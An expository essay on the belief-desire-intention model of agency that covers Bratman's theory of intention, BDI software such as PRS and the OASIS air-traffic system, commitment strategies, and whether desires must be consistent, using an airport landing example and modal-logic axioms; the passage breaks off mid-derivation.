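# Desires, goals and intentions in the belief-desire-intention model: the assumption that desires are consistent and feasible

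## The belief-desire-intention model and the systems built on it

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model describes an agent, human or artificial, by what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. It comes from the philosophy of action, chiefly the work of Michael Bratman at Stanford in the 1980s. Computer scientists adopted it almost at once and used it to control a mobile robot and to write software for space-shuttle fault diagnosis, telecommunications networks, air-combat simulation and air-traffic management. Others expressed the model in formal logic.

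In the philosophical version, a person may want two things that cannot both happen, or want something she cannot have. Only her intentions have to be consistent. Many of the formal theories and most of the implemented systems instead treat everything the agent desires as something it can pursue. This is safe as long as the agent's desires are consistent and feasible.

The basic vocabulary is small:

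- A **belief** is something the agent takes to be true of its surroundings. It may be wrong or out of date.
- A **desire** is a state of affairs the agent would like to hold. It may conflict with other desires or be unattainable.
- A **goal** is a desire that the agent has chosen to pursue.
- An **intention** is a goal or plan to which the agent has committed itself, and which constrains what it considers afterwards.
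- A **plan** is a recipe for reaching some state or responding to some event. Its steps are actions or further subgoals.
- A **plan library** is the stock of ready-made plans, written by the programmer, from which the system selects.

Georgeff, Pell and colleagues note in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a panel discussion from the late 1990s, that people commonly call desires "goals", "though somewhat loosely". In software, beliefs, desires and intentions are all data. A belief, for example, may be the value of a variable or a row in a database.

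### The problem of limited time

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in a way that undermines the assumptions behind its choice. They called an agent that needs time to deliberate "resource bounded".

In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff propose that a system store its chosen course of action as an intention and reconsider it only when something significant happens. They reject the approach of decision theory, in which an agent ranks actions by expected value and chooses again whenever circumstances change, because further changes occur while the agent is choosing. They also reject the approach of ordinary programs, which run to the end without checking whether the result is still worth having, because a system can then keep working towards something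 it can no longer achieve. Their proposal works only if the system can immediately recognise a potentially significant change, which they state as an assumption.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied how firmly an agent should hold to its plans. Georgeff and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind, in which a simulated robot moved around a grid collecting points that changed value, appeared and vanished. A "cautious" robot replanned at every change and a "bold" one only at crucial moments. A robot that never replanned did better than the cautious one when the grid changed slowly, but rapidly became worse as the changes sped up. Georgeff concluded that a system has to commit to its plans but also be able to reconsider them at the right moments.

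### From Bratman's book to working software

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which organise a person's activities over time and inform her further reasoning. A year later, he and two computer scientists, David Israel and Martha Pollack, sketched an architecture based on this account, which separates the plans an agent has adopted from the recipes for action it merely knows about.

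The architecture's means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in the missing steps of adopted plans, and its opportunity analyser proposes responses to changes in the environment. A compatibility filter removes options that clash with what the agent already intends. Deliberation weighs the remaining options against one another and produces new intentions. A separate override mechanism lets a clashing option through if it meets conditions set in advance, and the agent then reconsiders the intention it clashes with.

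Bratman and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with an imaginary repair robot, Rosie, who sets out to replace the picture tube of a faulty terminal. She finds that somebody has turned the contrast off. The override fires, she reconsiders, and she turns the contrast up, which is far cheaper than a new tube. In a second scenario she finds that the old tube is repairable, deliberates at length and decides to repair it, which is slightly better than replacing it but not by enough to justify the time she spent deciding. No setting of the override avoids every mistake, because making Rosie reconsider less often also makes her miss more changes worth making. The architecture requires plans to be consistent with each other and with beliefs, but the 1988 paper does not require desires to be consistent.

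Working software already existed by then. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987), Georgeff and Lansky described the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which they had built at SRI International and tested on a robot named Flakey. They were in regular contact with Bratman, Israel and Pollack, so the theory and the software developed together. PRS had a database of current beliefs, a set of "current goals or desires", a library of procedures and a stack of the procedures in progress. Georgeff and Lansky regarded that stack as the system's intentions. An interpreter matched goals and beliefs against the library, picked an applicable procedure and put it on the stack.

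In its test, the robot Flakey acted as an astronaut's assistant on a make-believe space station. It planned a route to a room and drove there through corridors. When a person at the keyboard simulated a jet malfunction, Flakey interrupted this task and began to diagnose the fault. Goals such as fetching a wrench and diagnosing a jet can conflict, so Georgeff and Lansky used "metalevel" procedures, which choose among goals and other procedures, to determine which task took priority. PRS could therefore hold conflicting goals, as long as someone had written rules for ranking them.

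Georgeff and Ingrand, in *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, applied PRS to a simulation of the space shuttle's thruster system. In one of their examples, PRS holds several intentions at once. When it receives a request to close a valve, it forms an intention to get that done. For the roughly two seconds the valve takes to move, its indicator disagrees with its switch and passes through a reading that can also signal a fault. PRS forms two more intentions to watch these discrepancies. The one watching the possible fault reading suspends itself until the switch and indicator agree or ten seconds have passed, and alerts the crew or mission control only if the reading persists.

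A successor, the distributed MultiAgent Reasoning System (dMARS), followed. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, by then at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, supplied the theory. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) presented a logic of belief, goal and intention in which none can be reduced to the others. Their 1995 paper connected the logic to the software and reported on its use. In one air-combat simulator, replacing FORTRAN rules with BDI plans cut the time needed to change a pilot's tactics from two months to less than a day.

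The software never matched the theory closely. Pollack, in her contribution to the panel by Georgeff and colleagues, distinguished three things that are often all called BDI: any model that uses belief, desire and intention; models that adopt Bratman's specific claim that existing intentions narrow further reasoning; and PRS, a programming environment in which a designer may follow that claim or ignore it. Rao (1996) observed that implemented systems had tended to use the three attitudes as data structures, whereas the logics treat them as modal operators, and he proposed the language AgentSpeak(L) to connect the two. Later languages and platforms in the same family include Jason, JACK, Jadex, 3APL, 2APL and GOAL.

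### An airport with conflicting objectives

The 1995 paper contains a small example that shows the difficulty with desires well. Controllers ask an air-traffic system to land flight QF001 at 19:00, to land QF003 at 19:01 and to maximise runway throughput. Rao and Georgeff remark that the system may not be able to achieve all of these together, and in a footnote they distinguish desires from goals on the ground that desires may be "mutually incompatible". (The logic later in the same paper nevertheless requires desires to be consistent.)

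Rao and Georgeff do not say what would make the three objectives clash. Suppose that both flights use one runway and that successive landings must be at least two minutes apart. The two-minute figure is only an illustration, since they mention separation between aircraft as one input to the scheduling but give no number.

Because landings need two minutes between them, the system can land QF001 at 19:00 or QF003 at 19:01, assuming that each aircraft can reach the runway in time, but not both. The two desires are logically consistent and conflict only given the belief that landings must be spaced this way, so a program that compared only the desires would find no conflict.

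Maximum throughput is compatible with landing either QF001 at 19:00 or QF003 at 19:01. With two-minute gaps, the runway can take at most thirty landings an hour. A full stream of arrivals on the even minutes reaches that rate and includes QF001, while a full stream on the odd minutes also reaches it and includes QF003.

### The interpreter loop

The 1995 paper also sets out the cycle that a BDI system repeats for as long as it runs. The system holds its beliefs, desires and intentions in three data structures and keeps a queue of incoming events. Each pass through the loop has seven steps, shown here with the airport requests:

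1. **Generate options.** The option generator reads the event queue and returns a list of things the system could do. For QF001 these might include a change of speed or a shorter flight path.
2. **Deliberate.** The deliberator selects some of the options for adoption.
3. **Update intentions.** The system adds the selected options to its intentions.
4. **Execute.** If some intention calls for a single basic action at this moment, such as telling QF001 to slow down, the system performs it.
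5. **Take in events.** Reports that arrived during the cycle, for example a new wind reading, join the queue.
6. **Drop successful attitudes.** The system removes desires that have come true and intentions it has carried out. Once QF001 has landed at 19:00, that desire goes.
7. **Drop impossible attitudes.** The system removes desires that have become impossible and intentions it can no longer realise.

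To drop a successful desire, the system must have a description of the desired state and be able to compare it with its beliefs. This is easy for a landing at 19:00 but much harder for maximum throughput, because using the runway as fully as possible is never finished. To drop an impossible desire, the system must establish that no course of action open to it would bring about the desired state in any possible future.

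A system that tests each desire separately for impossibility would miss the conflict between the two flights, even if the test were perfect. At 18:50 each landing is possible, so the system keeps both desires. Once QF001 touches down at 19:00, QF003 can no longer land at 19:01, and the loop would then drop that desire with one minute to go and the aircraft on final approach. To catch the conflict earlier, the system has to compare the desires with each other, given the separation rule, while it deliberates or updates its intentions. Rao and Georgeff allow for this by making updates to beliefs, desires and intentions subject to "compatibility requirements", but they leave the content of those requirements, and the method of deliberation, to the designer.

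They also concede that the loop, taken literally, is not a practical program, because it requires logically closed sets of beliefs, desires and intentions, and proof procedures that no computer can carry out. They instead present a simplified version of PRS, which keeps the same loop but stores only plain facts about the current state of the world, without "or" or "if-then". Plans come from the library, each with a triggering event and a precondition. An intention is a stack of plans in progress, like the call stack in an ordinary program. Their list of simplifications covers beliefs, plans and intentions but does not say how to represent a desire. Plain current facts cannot express a general rule such as "landings must be two minutes apart", so the programmer has to build the rule into the plans or into separate code.

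### Three commitment strategies

How long an agent should hold on to an intention is a separate choice, and the 1991 paper defines three rules for it. Rao and Georgeff picture the future as a tree of branching paths. "Inevitable" means true on every path from the present moment, "optional" means true on at least one, and ◇φ means that φ holds at some point along a path. The axiom for a *blindly committed* agent reads:

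INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ) )

In words, if the agent intends that φ will come about, then on every path it keeps that intention until (U) it believes φ. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention when it no longer believes that φ is possible, ¬BEL(optional ◇φ). An *open-minded* agent drops it when it believes φ or when φ is no longer among its goals, ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ).

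Suppose that the system intends to land QF003 at 19:01.

| Strategy | A headwind puts 19:01 out of reach | Controllers withdraw the request |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Keeps the intention and rejects the contrary evidence | Keeps the intention |
| Single-minded | Drops it | Keeps it while the landing still seems possible |
| Open-minded | Drops it | Drops it |

The open-minded agent drops the intention in the headwind case because another axiom in the same paper limits an agent's goals to what it believes it could achieve. When the agent loses that belief, it loses the goal and, with it, the intention.

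Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent holds an intention forever, and they prove that a blindly committed agent will therefore always come to believe that it has achieved what it intended. If the intended state was unattainable from the start, that belief must be false. The theorem guarantees real success only if the agent's beliefs are also true, a condition that Rao and Georgeff admit is often difficult for real agents to meet.

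OASIS, the airport system they built, was single-minded. In 1995 it was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data, running up to seventy or eighty software agents at once. Each arriving aircraft had its own agent, and several other agents had wider duties. One of these, the sequencer, set the order of landings and a time for each aircraft. It kept to that schedule until all the aircraft had landed or until it no longer believed that the next one could make its slot. If the wind shifted but every aircraft could still arrive on time, the sequencer did not reconsider the schedule. It accounted for the separation between aircraft before assigning any times, so each aircraft agent received a desired arrival time that was already compatible with the others.

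## What separates a desire, a goal and an intention

Suppose a researcher wants to play basketball this afternoon and also wants to finish a paper, but knows she has time for only one. Both are desires, and she can have both without making a mistake. While she considers acting on them, each is a **candidate goal**, a desire she might pursue but has not yet checked for feasibility and for consistency with the rest. If she chooses the paper, finishing it becomes her goal. Once she settles on writing from two until six, she has an intention. She then turns down a meeting at four, looks for the data she will need, and does not weigh basketball against writing again unless something changes.

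Bratman (1984) uses the basketball example in *Two Faces of Intention* to separate desires from intentions, and he argues at length for that boundary. The boundaries of "goal", which lies between the two, are much less settled.

### Four features of intentions

Bratman starts from the facts that people have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate what they do now with what they and others will do later. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he asks why anyone forms intentions for the future instead of waiting until the time comes. He answers that deciding early lets people think while they have time, and lets them and others rely on the decision. An attitude that serves these purposes needs four features.

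**Intentions control conduct.** If Bratman plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one. A desire may not lead him to try, even if it is his strongest. In his 1987 book, he imagines that his strongest desire is to go to Tanner library at noon. When noon comes, he may still be deliberating because he has not settled whether to go. Sinhababu (2013) quotes this example in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* to dispute it.

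**People do not normally reconsider their intentions without a reason.** If Bratman only desired to go to the library, he might keep thinking about going to a concert instead, but once he intended to go to the library, he would normally stop. Some new beliefs oblige a person to reconsider, above all the belief that she cannot do what she intends. Other beliefs give her only some reason to reconsider, such as the belief that theatre tickets cost more than she expected.

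**Intentions prompt reasoning about means.** Bratman intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday, so he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. Someone who would merely like to be in San Francisco does not need to plan the trip. This also separates what people intend from what they expect. A marathon runner who intends to be at the track by nine looks for ways to get there, but she does not look for ways to wear down her sneakers, even if she believes the race will do so.

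**Intentions must be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs.** Bratman cannot take the afternoon limo to the airport because he plans to meet a friend that afternoon. He could take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by comparing speed, convenience and cost. He still chooses based on his desires and beliefs, but only among the options that his existing plans allow.

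The 1984 paper distinguishes two degrees of consistency. A person's intentions are *weakly consistent* if she could combine them all into a plan that does not contradict itself, and *strongly consistent* if she could combine them into a plan that is also consistent with her beliefs. If the researcher intended both to play basketball this afternoon and to finish her paper, her intentions would be weakly consistent, since logic does not rule out doing both. They would not be strongly consistent, because she believes she has time for only one. Bratman requires strong consistency, "other things equal", on the ground that a plan cannot coordinate anything if nobody could carry it out in the world as the planner believes it to be.

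He also wants intentions to combine, so that if it is rational to intend A and rational to intend B, it is not irrational to intend both together. This requirement is similar to but weaker than *agglomeration*, the principle that anyone who has an attitude to p and the same attitude to q also has it to "p and q". Desires do not combine in this way, since someone may want tea and want coffee without wanting to drink both.

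A desire may have some of these effects; for example, people often think about how to get what they want. But even a strong desire does not require a person to act on it or look for the means. Bratman concludes that an intention is not just a strong desire. He describes his argument in the 1984 paper as indirect. It sketches a theory in which intention is a separate attitude, and the plausibility of that theory counts against reducing intention to desire and belief.

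### Why conflicting desires are not irrational

Bernard Williams compared conflicts of desire with conflicts of belief in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), an essay about moral conflict. A belief is mistaken if it is false, so when two beliefs cannot both be true, at least one is mistaken, and anyone who notices the conflict has a reason to doubt them. Two desires, however, can conflict without either being a mistake. The researcher learns from the conflict that she will miss something, but not that basketball or the paper is not worth wanting.

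Conflicts between beliefs and conflicts between desires also end differently. Someone who decides which of two conflicting beliefs is false stops holding it, but the researcher who chooses the paper may still want to play and regret missing the game. Williams thought that moral obligations resemble desires in this respect. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why a person *should* feel regret for not acting on a defeated reason. This is a problem for his account of obligation but not for the point about desires, because the researcher can still want to play whether or not regret is appropriate.

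Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, notes that Williams stressed that moral conflicts depend on how the world happens to be. The same is true of most conflicts between desires. If the researcher had a free evening as well, she could satisfy both desires without changing either. An agent's desires may therefore pass a consistency check today and fail it tomorrow, even if the desires stay the same.

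Williams therefore rejected agglomeration for "ought", the principle that a person who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both. Beirlaen agrees that moral conflicts are possible but thinks rejecting every application of the principle is too crude.

An agent with conflicting desires must leave some of them unsatisfied. *Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) proposes that a plan should satisfy at least some of the agent's important ends and conflict with as few of the others as possible. On this view, a perfectly rational plan may rule out things the agent wants.

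### Wishes and wants

Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, gives separate names to desires before and after the agent has considered what is practical. *Wishes* need not be feasible and typically conflict. *Wants* are the wishes that survive as practical goals. A wish can fail to become a want in several ways:

- It conflicts with a belief. Someone would like a long vacation but cannot get the time off work.
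- It conflicts with another wish, given what the agent believes. She would like a long vacation and would also like to save more money this year, and she cannot do both.
- It conflicts with an intention. She would like to take a nap but intends to catch a plane.

Thomason calls wishes "prima facie" desires, which carry some weight but which the agent can set aside. Wants are "all-things-considered" desires. He draws the same distinction for beliefs. For example, a father has reason to believe that the porch light is on, because it was on when he last looked, and reason to believe that it is off, because he asked his daughter to turn it off. All things considered, he believes that it is off.

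Thomason's logic, however, gives beliefs priority over desires wherever the two conflict, to prevent wishful thinking. Suppose a hiker believes that it will rain and that rain will make him wet, but he would prefer to stay dry. If his preference could override his beliefs, he would conclude that he will stay dry.

Thomason shows with another example that even this priority does not ensure that a surviving wish is feasible. Someone would like decaffeinated coffee and believes that he can have it only if the café has some, but he has no belief about whether it does. Nothing conflicts with his wish, so it survives, and it then follows in the logic that decaffeinated coffee must be available. Thomason presents this as a defect of the basic logic. A desire counts as a feasible goal only if the agent has no contrary belief and also has a reason to think that something it can do would bring about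 the desired state.

An agent may not be able to tell whether its desires are consistent and feasible before it starts to plan. Thomason describes a traveller who has definite ideas about what she would like to see on a vacation. When she works through the finances and the schedule, she discovers that the trip would cost too much and involve too much time travelling, so she visits fewer places. Her desires looked like goals before she planned for them, but it would have been safer to treat them as candidate goals until then.

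### Where different authors put the goal

Thomason's wants are close to goals as defined here. Other authors define the terms differently. John Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, describes BDI systems as having "desires (goals)" and "intentions (plans)", which leaves no separate category for a desire that the agent has chosen. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in their course slides, use "intention" for the state of affairs that an agent decides to achieve and reserve "plan" for the way of achieving it.

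| Source | What a goal is | What an intention is |
|---|---|---|
| Georgeff and Lansky | The same as a desire | A procedure in progress |
| Rao and Georgeff | A chosen desire, consistent with the others and believed achievable | A separate attitude, held according to a commitment strategy |
| Thomason | A desire that survives practical reasoning | A commitment that limits later wishes |
| *Planning Agents* | The same as a desire | A plan |
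| Wooldridge and colleagues | No separate stage between desire and intention | A state of affairs that the agent has decided to achieve |

These differences affect what it means to say that an agent's goals are consistent. Rao and Georgeff require consistency only among desires the agent has already chosen. Under Pollock's usage, the requirement would apply to every desire, which would rule out the conflicting desires the researcher has on an ordinary afternoon.

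Authors also disagree about whether an intention is directed at an action or a result. In *The semantics of behavior*, Roos points out that Bratman's intentions are actions that a person describes loosely at first and then refines. Someone intends to go to Rome, then to go in the first week of May, then to go by train. The formal logics instead describe the intention by its result, being in Rome. Roos argues that they cannot represent this refinement. Describing intentions by their results also makes them look more like goals, since both are then states of affairs and only the axioms distinguish them.

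### The player with two targets

Bratman's best-known example challenges the rule that the goals an agent is actively pursuing must be consistent. A player guides a missile towards a target in a video game. The game is difficult and she doubts she will succeed, but she is skilled and hits the target in just the way she was trying to. Bratman says she hits it intentionally. He then supposes that she is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. She misses target 2 but hits target 1, and she still hits it intentionally.

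Finally, he supposes that she knows the games are linked. Hitting either target brings a reward, but the machines shut down if she is about to hit both at once, so she can hit either target but not both. She decides to try for each, because she thinks the better chance of hitting one of them outweighs the risk of a shutdown.

Bratman gives no figures, but a small calculation shows when playing both games is sensible. Suppose that she has the same chance *p* of an accurate shot in each game, that the shots are independent, that playing both does not spoil her aim, and that two accurate shots always shut the machines down. If she plays one game, she wins with probability *p*. If she plays both, she wins when exactly one shot is accurate, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Playing both gives her a better chance when *p* is above zero but below one half, meaning that she is more likely to miss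 each target than to hit it. It raises her chance of winning from 30% to 42% if *p* = 0.3, but lowers it from 80% to 32% if *p* = 0.8.

Bratman uses the case against what he calls the Simple View, according to which anyone who does something intentionally must intend to do it:

1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, she therefore intends to hit target 1.
3. Her attitude to target 2 is exactly the same, so she also intends to hit target 2.
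4. She knows that she cannot hit both, so these intentions are not strongly consistent, and it would be irrational to have both.
5. She is not irrational. Giving each game a try is perfectly reasonable.

He concludes that the Simple View is false and that she intends to hit neither target, although she is trying to hit each.

A defender of the Simple View might reply that the reward gives her a good reason to have both intentions, even though they are inconsistent. Bratman answers that she only has to *try* to hit each target to have the best chance of the reward. The defender might also reply that only intentions about the future have to be consistent. Bratman points out that the games may be part of her plan for the day, which still has to be consistent while she is playing.

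One could also deny that she hits target 1 intentionally, and say that what she hits intentionally is just *one of the two*. Bratman accepts this description for someone who fires a single gun in the general direction of two targets. But his player watches target 1, adjusts her aim by it, and stops when she sees that she has hit it.

Bratman suggests that the player might intend to try for each target, to hit each one if she can, or simply to hit one of the two. Intending to try for a target and intending to hit it can lead to the same hand movements, but intending to hit target 1 would require her to rule out anything incompatible with hitting it, including hitting target 2. If she intended only to try for target 1, she would still be free to try for target 2.

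If a goal is a desire that an agent has chosen to pursue, the player has two goals that she knows are incompatible. A program that could not pursue conflicting goals would play only one game and, with the figures above, lose twelve percentage points. A designer could avoid this by requiring only intentions to be consistent and letting the program intend to *try* for each target. Alternatively, the designer could give the program the single goal of hitting either target and treat the two games as means to it. The goals would then be consistent, but the program would still need a separate description of each target to aim at it and detect a hit.

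Some philosophers conclude instead that the player intends to hit both targets and that this is rational. Núñez (2020) sets out their reasons in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*. They hold that trying to do something implies intending to do it, or that having a goal is the same as intending it, since both mean being settled on pursuing it. Some appeal to the Simple View.

Núñez offers a weaker rule that these philosophers could accept. The usual rule forbids a person to intend two ends she believes are incompatible. Núñez's rule forbids her to intend an end only if she believes that *intending* it would prevent something else she intends. The player does not believe that intending to hit target 1 would make her miss target 2, because she may well miss target 1 anyway. If target 1 were so easy that intending to hit it guaranteed a hit, intending to hit it would sabotage her attempt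 at target 2. Núñez claims only that the known counterexamples do not refute his rule, not that the rule is correct.

The weaker rule still rules out intending both landings at the airport. If a system can reliably land QF001 at 19:00 once it intends to, it must expect that intention to make QF003 miss its 19:01 landing, so it should not intend both. The video game example shows that conflicting goals can be worth pursuing when each attempt is uncertain, but it does not support adopting two reliable plans that block each other.

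Hugh McCann, Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny have raised a more general doubt about whether rationality demands this sort of coherence. Perhaps people should just do what they have most reason to do, and consistency has no value in itself. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman concedes that the general usefulness of planning does not fully explain why inconsistency is a fault in a particular case. He adds that norms such as consistency track conditions of a planning agent's self-governance.

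### Can belief and desire do the work of intention?

Many philosophers have thought that a theory of action needs only beliefs and desires. In his early work, Donald Davidson held that to act intentionally is to act because of a suitable desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. On this view, someone who raises her arm to signal for a cab wants a cab to stop and believes that raising her arm will help, and there is no further state of intending. Robert Audi, Monroe Beardsley and Paul Churchland argued that intention itself reduces to beliefs and desires. Ferrero recounts in *Intention* that Davidson reversed his position in 1978, when he turned to intentions for future action.

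Davidson still compared such an intention to "an interim report" on what seems desirable given present beliefs, and saw no general reason to stick to it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman replies that this overlooks the effort of reconsidering. Suppose that someone on her way to the theatre learns that a string quartet is playing nearby. If she stopped to think it over, she would choose the quartet. But she would also have to rethink whatever else she had arranged around the play, and the better evening might not be worth the effort. In that case, her earlier intention makes it reasonable for her to go to the theatre, although she would reasonably have chosen the quartet had she been deciding from scratch.

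Sinhababu offers the most direct answer to Bratman. On his account, a person intends an outcome if she desires it, believes that she will be in a situation where some behaviour of hers would make it more likely, and is so disposed that recognising the situation would move her to begin that behaviour without further practical reasoning. The chance of success can be tiny. A basketball player who shoots from behind the halfway line as time runs out intends the ball to go in. Sinhababu then takes Bratman's features one at a time:

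- **Control of conduct.** Bratman's library example shows that a desire on its own may not lead to action. The reductive theory is about a desire *combined with a belief about means*, and that combination does move people to act.
- **Resistance to reconsideration.** People do not keep re-examining their beliefs either, so this needs no special explanation. They also sometimes change an intention without learning anything new. Susie intends to leave Robert and knows exactly how he will plead with her, but she changes her mind when she sees him, because vivid images strengthen desires.
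- **Reasoning about means.** A desire directs a person's attention to whatever might bring about its object, so it already prompts this kind of reasoning.
- **Consistency.** People who intend to do something usually believe that they will do it. Someone who believes that he will be at the library at noon will not plan to be elsewhere, just as someone who believes that he will not be Pope at noon cannot intend to issue a papal bull then.

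The explanation of consistency is the most doubtful of these. Bratman had already described a man who plans to stop at a bookstore on his way home but knows that he becomes absent-minded on his bicycle. The man does not believe that he will stop, because he may well forget, so on Sinhababu's explanation he has no firm belief that would keep him from making a conflicting plan. Yet it would be a mistake for him to also plan to go straight home. Sinhababu could reply that a less firm belief excludes conflicting plans less firmly, as he says of a drinker who keeps changing her mind between vodka and tequila. But the cyclist has not changed his mind and doubts only that he will remember his plan.

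Sinhababu's conditions also lead to a different conclusion about the video game. The player wants to hit each target, believes that her efforts make each hit more likely, and is ready to act, so by his definition she intends to hit both. Since she does not believe that she will hit either target, her beliefs do not conflict, and his explanation of why inconsistent intentions are strange does not apply to her.

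The philosophical dispute remains open and includes more than these two positions. *Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects the view that intention is a plan-like mental state, which it describes as overwhelmingly predominant. It argues that someone who acts with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or failing at doing it, and that no single mental state is common to both cases.

Builders of BDI systems do not have to wait until it is settled whether human intentions are made of beliefs and desires, because a separate store of intentions may be good engineering even if people have nothing like it. Sinhababu's theory is about how people come to have intentions, and he grants that engineers could follow Bratman and build artificial agents whose intentions are not made of beliefs and desires.

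### The objection from decision theory

Decision theorists have a different reason to doubt that an agent needs three attitudes. An agent can rank actions by expected value using only beliefs about how likely each outcome is and desires that determine how much it values each one. It can also handle conflicting desires by trading them off. The researcher would assign values to basketball and the paper, then do whichever has the higher value.

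Bratman and colleagues accept that this may be a plausible model of an agent with unlimited resources. Like Rao and Georgeff, they point out that real agents have limited time. They also object that decision theory takes the list of alternatives as given. Before a traveller can compare a cab with a bus, she has to work out that both go to the airport, and she needs a reason to be thinking about the airport. A plan she has already adopted gives her that reason and rules out many alternatives before she compares the rest.

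Bratman says that the rational force of intentions ultimately depends on how much the whole practice of planning contributes to satisfying rational desires. This defence therefore does not require intentions to matter for their own sake, and a decision theorist could accept them as a way to reduce deliberation.

Intentions save effort only if checking an option against existing plans takes less work than deliberating about it. Bratman and colleagues therefore accept imperfect checks. A "leaky" filter sometimes lets through an option that conflicts with the agent's plans, and a "clogged" one sometimes blocks an option that would have fitted. A fast check may therefore let through some inconsistent intentions, even in an architecture that requires intentions to be consistent.

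## What it means for desires to be consistent

Whoever writes a consistency check, fast or slow, first has to decide what it should test. Authors use "consistent" for several conditions on a set of desires:

- **No contradictory pair.** The agent never desires both p and not-p, for example that QF001 land at 19:00 and that it not land at 19:00.
- **Joint consistency by logic alone.** At least one conceivable situation would satisfy all the desires together. Bratman's weak consistency is the same condition applied to intentions.
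- **Joint consistency given the agent's beliefs.** At least one situation that the agent believes possible would satisfy them all. This corresponds to Bratman's strong consistency.

Each condition is stricter than the one above it. The designer also has to say whether the agent must satisfy the desires at the same time or may satisfy them one after another.

### Three desires that agree in pairs

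The airport example shows how these conditions come apart. Keep the illustrative rule that landings must be two minutes apart, and leave out maximum throughput, which is compatible with either landing. Suppose that the rule is itself something the system desires, because the safety department has asked for it just as the controllers asked for the landing times. The system then has three desires:

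- *a*: QF001 lands at 19:00.
- *b*: QF003 lands at 19:01.
- *s*: all landings are at least two minutes apart.

The system can satisfy *a* and *b* by landing the aircraft one minute apart. It can satisfy *a* and *s* by holding QF003 until 19:02, or *b* and *s* by holding QF001 until 19:03, but it cannot satisfy all three. A program that compared the desires in pairs would find no conflict, although the set is inconsistent by logic alone (counting clock arithmetic as logic).

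If the separation rule is a belief, as it was originally, only *a* and *b* are desires, and they conflict only given that belief. A program that tested the whole set of desires but ignored beliefs would miss this conflict, though it would catch it if the rule were a desire.

The choice also affects what the system may give up. If *s* is a desire, the system can resolve the conflict by dropping *s* and landing the aircraft a minute apart. If *s* is a belief, the system must drop one of the landing times instead. Treating *s* as a belief is safer but not quite accurate, because two aircraft physically can land a minute apart, and the belief will be false whenever two of them do.

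### At one moment or over time

Suppose the owner of a white door wants it to be red and also wants it to be blue. The door cannot be both at once, but she could paint it red this year and blue next year. In the notation used earlier, where ◇ means "at some point along a path", ◇red ∧ ◇blue is consistent, while ◇(red ∧ blue) is not.

*Formal Methods in DAI*, a textbook chapter by Singh, Rao and Georgeff on logic for distributed artificial intelligence, uses the more lenient reading for intentions. It says that an agent intends p if p comes about at some point on every future course the agent has selected. An agent that intends p and intends q therefore intends to achieve both, in either order or at the same time. The owner can consistently intend the door to be red and intend it to be blue, and can even intend it to be open and intend it to be closed.

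This is too lenient for many desires, because people who want a red door usually want it to stay red. If she wants the door to become red for good and also blue for good, no order of painting will satisfy her. Spreading the landings over time does not satisfy the controllers either, because they want the flights to land at specific times. If they had asked only for both flights to land, the system could have landed them two minutes apart.

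### Desires as sets of possible worlds

Most BDI logics define desire by means of *possible worlds*. A possible world is a complete way things might be. For each agent in each situation, the logic picks out certain worlds as the ones that are as the agent would like them to be. Logicians call these worlds *desire-accessible*. The agent desires p exactly when p is true in every one of them:

DES(p) is true at world w if and only if p is true at every world that is desire-accessible from w.

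Suppose that only two worlds are desire-accessible for a controller. QF001 lands at 19:00 in both, but the wind is northerly in one and southerly in the other. The controller then desires the 19:00 landing and has no desire about the wind.

Under this definition, an agent desires everything that is true in all its accessible worlds, including things nobody would think of asking for. For example, the statement "QF001 lands at 19:00 or catches fire" is true in both of the controller's worlds, so he also desires this.

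### The axioms and what follows from them

The standard logic of desire has two axioms and a rule:

- **K:** DES(p → q) → (DES(p) → DES(q)). If the agent desires that p imply q, and desires p, then it desires q. Rao and Georgeff call this being "closed under implication".
- **D:** DES(p) → ¬DES(¬p). An agent that desires p does not desire not-p.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem of the logic, then so is DES(p). The agent desires every logical truth.

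K and necessitation follow from the definition of desire, whichever worlds are accessible. D holds only if at least one world is always accessible, a property logicians call *seriality*. Singh and colleagues also give D as the main axiom of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, where it means that nobody is obliged both to bring something about and to bring about its opposite. Bernard Williams's objections to treating moral conflicts this way, described earlier, therefore concern much the same logic.

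Agglomeration for desires follows from K and necessitation without any help from D:

1. p → (q → (p ∧ q)) is a logical truth.
2. By necessitation, DES(p → (q → (p ∧ q))).
3. By K, DES(p) → DES(q → (p ∧ q)).
4. By K again, DES(q → (p ∧ q)) → (DES(q) → DES(p ∧ q)).
5. From 3 and 4, (DES(p) ∧ DES(q)) → DES(p ∧ q).

The same result follows more quickly from the possible worlds. If p and q are each true in every accessible world, then "p and q" is true in every accessible world. In this logic, someone who wants to drink tea and wants to drink coffee therefore wants to drink both.

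D rules out desiring both p and not-p. If an agent desires p, D implies that it does not desire not-p.

D mentions only two desires, p and not-p, and so might seem to leave the three airport desires alone. It does not, because K and necessitation let the system combine them first:

1. The system desires *a*, *b* and *s*.
2. By agglomeration, it desires *a* ∧ *b*.
3. Landings at 19:00 and 19:01 are less than two minutes apart, so (*a* ∧ *b*) → ¬*s* is a logical truth.
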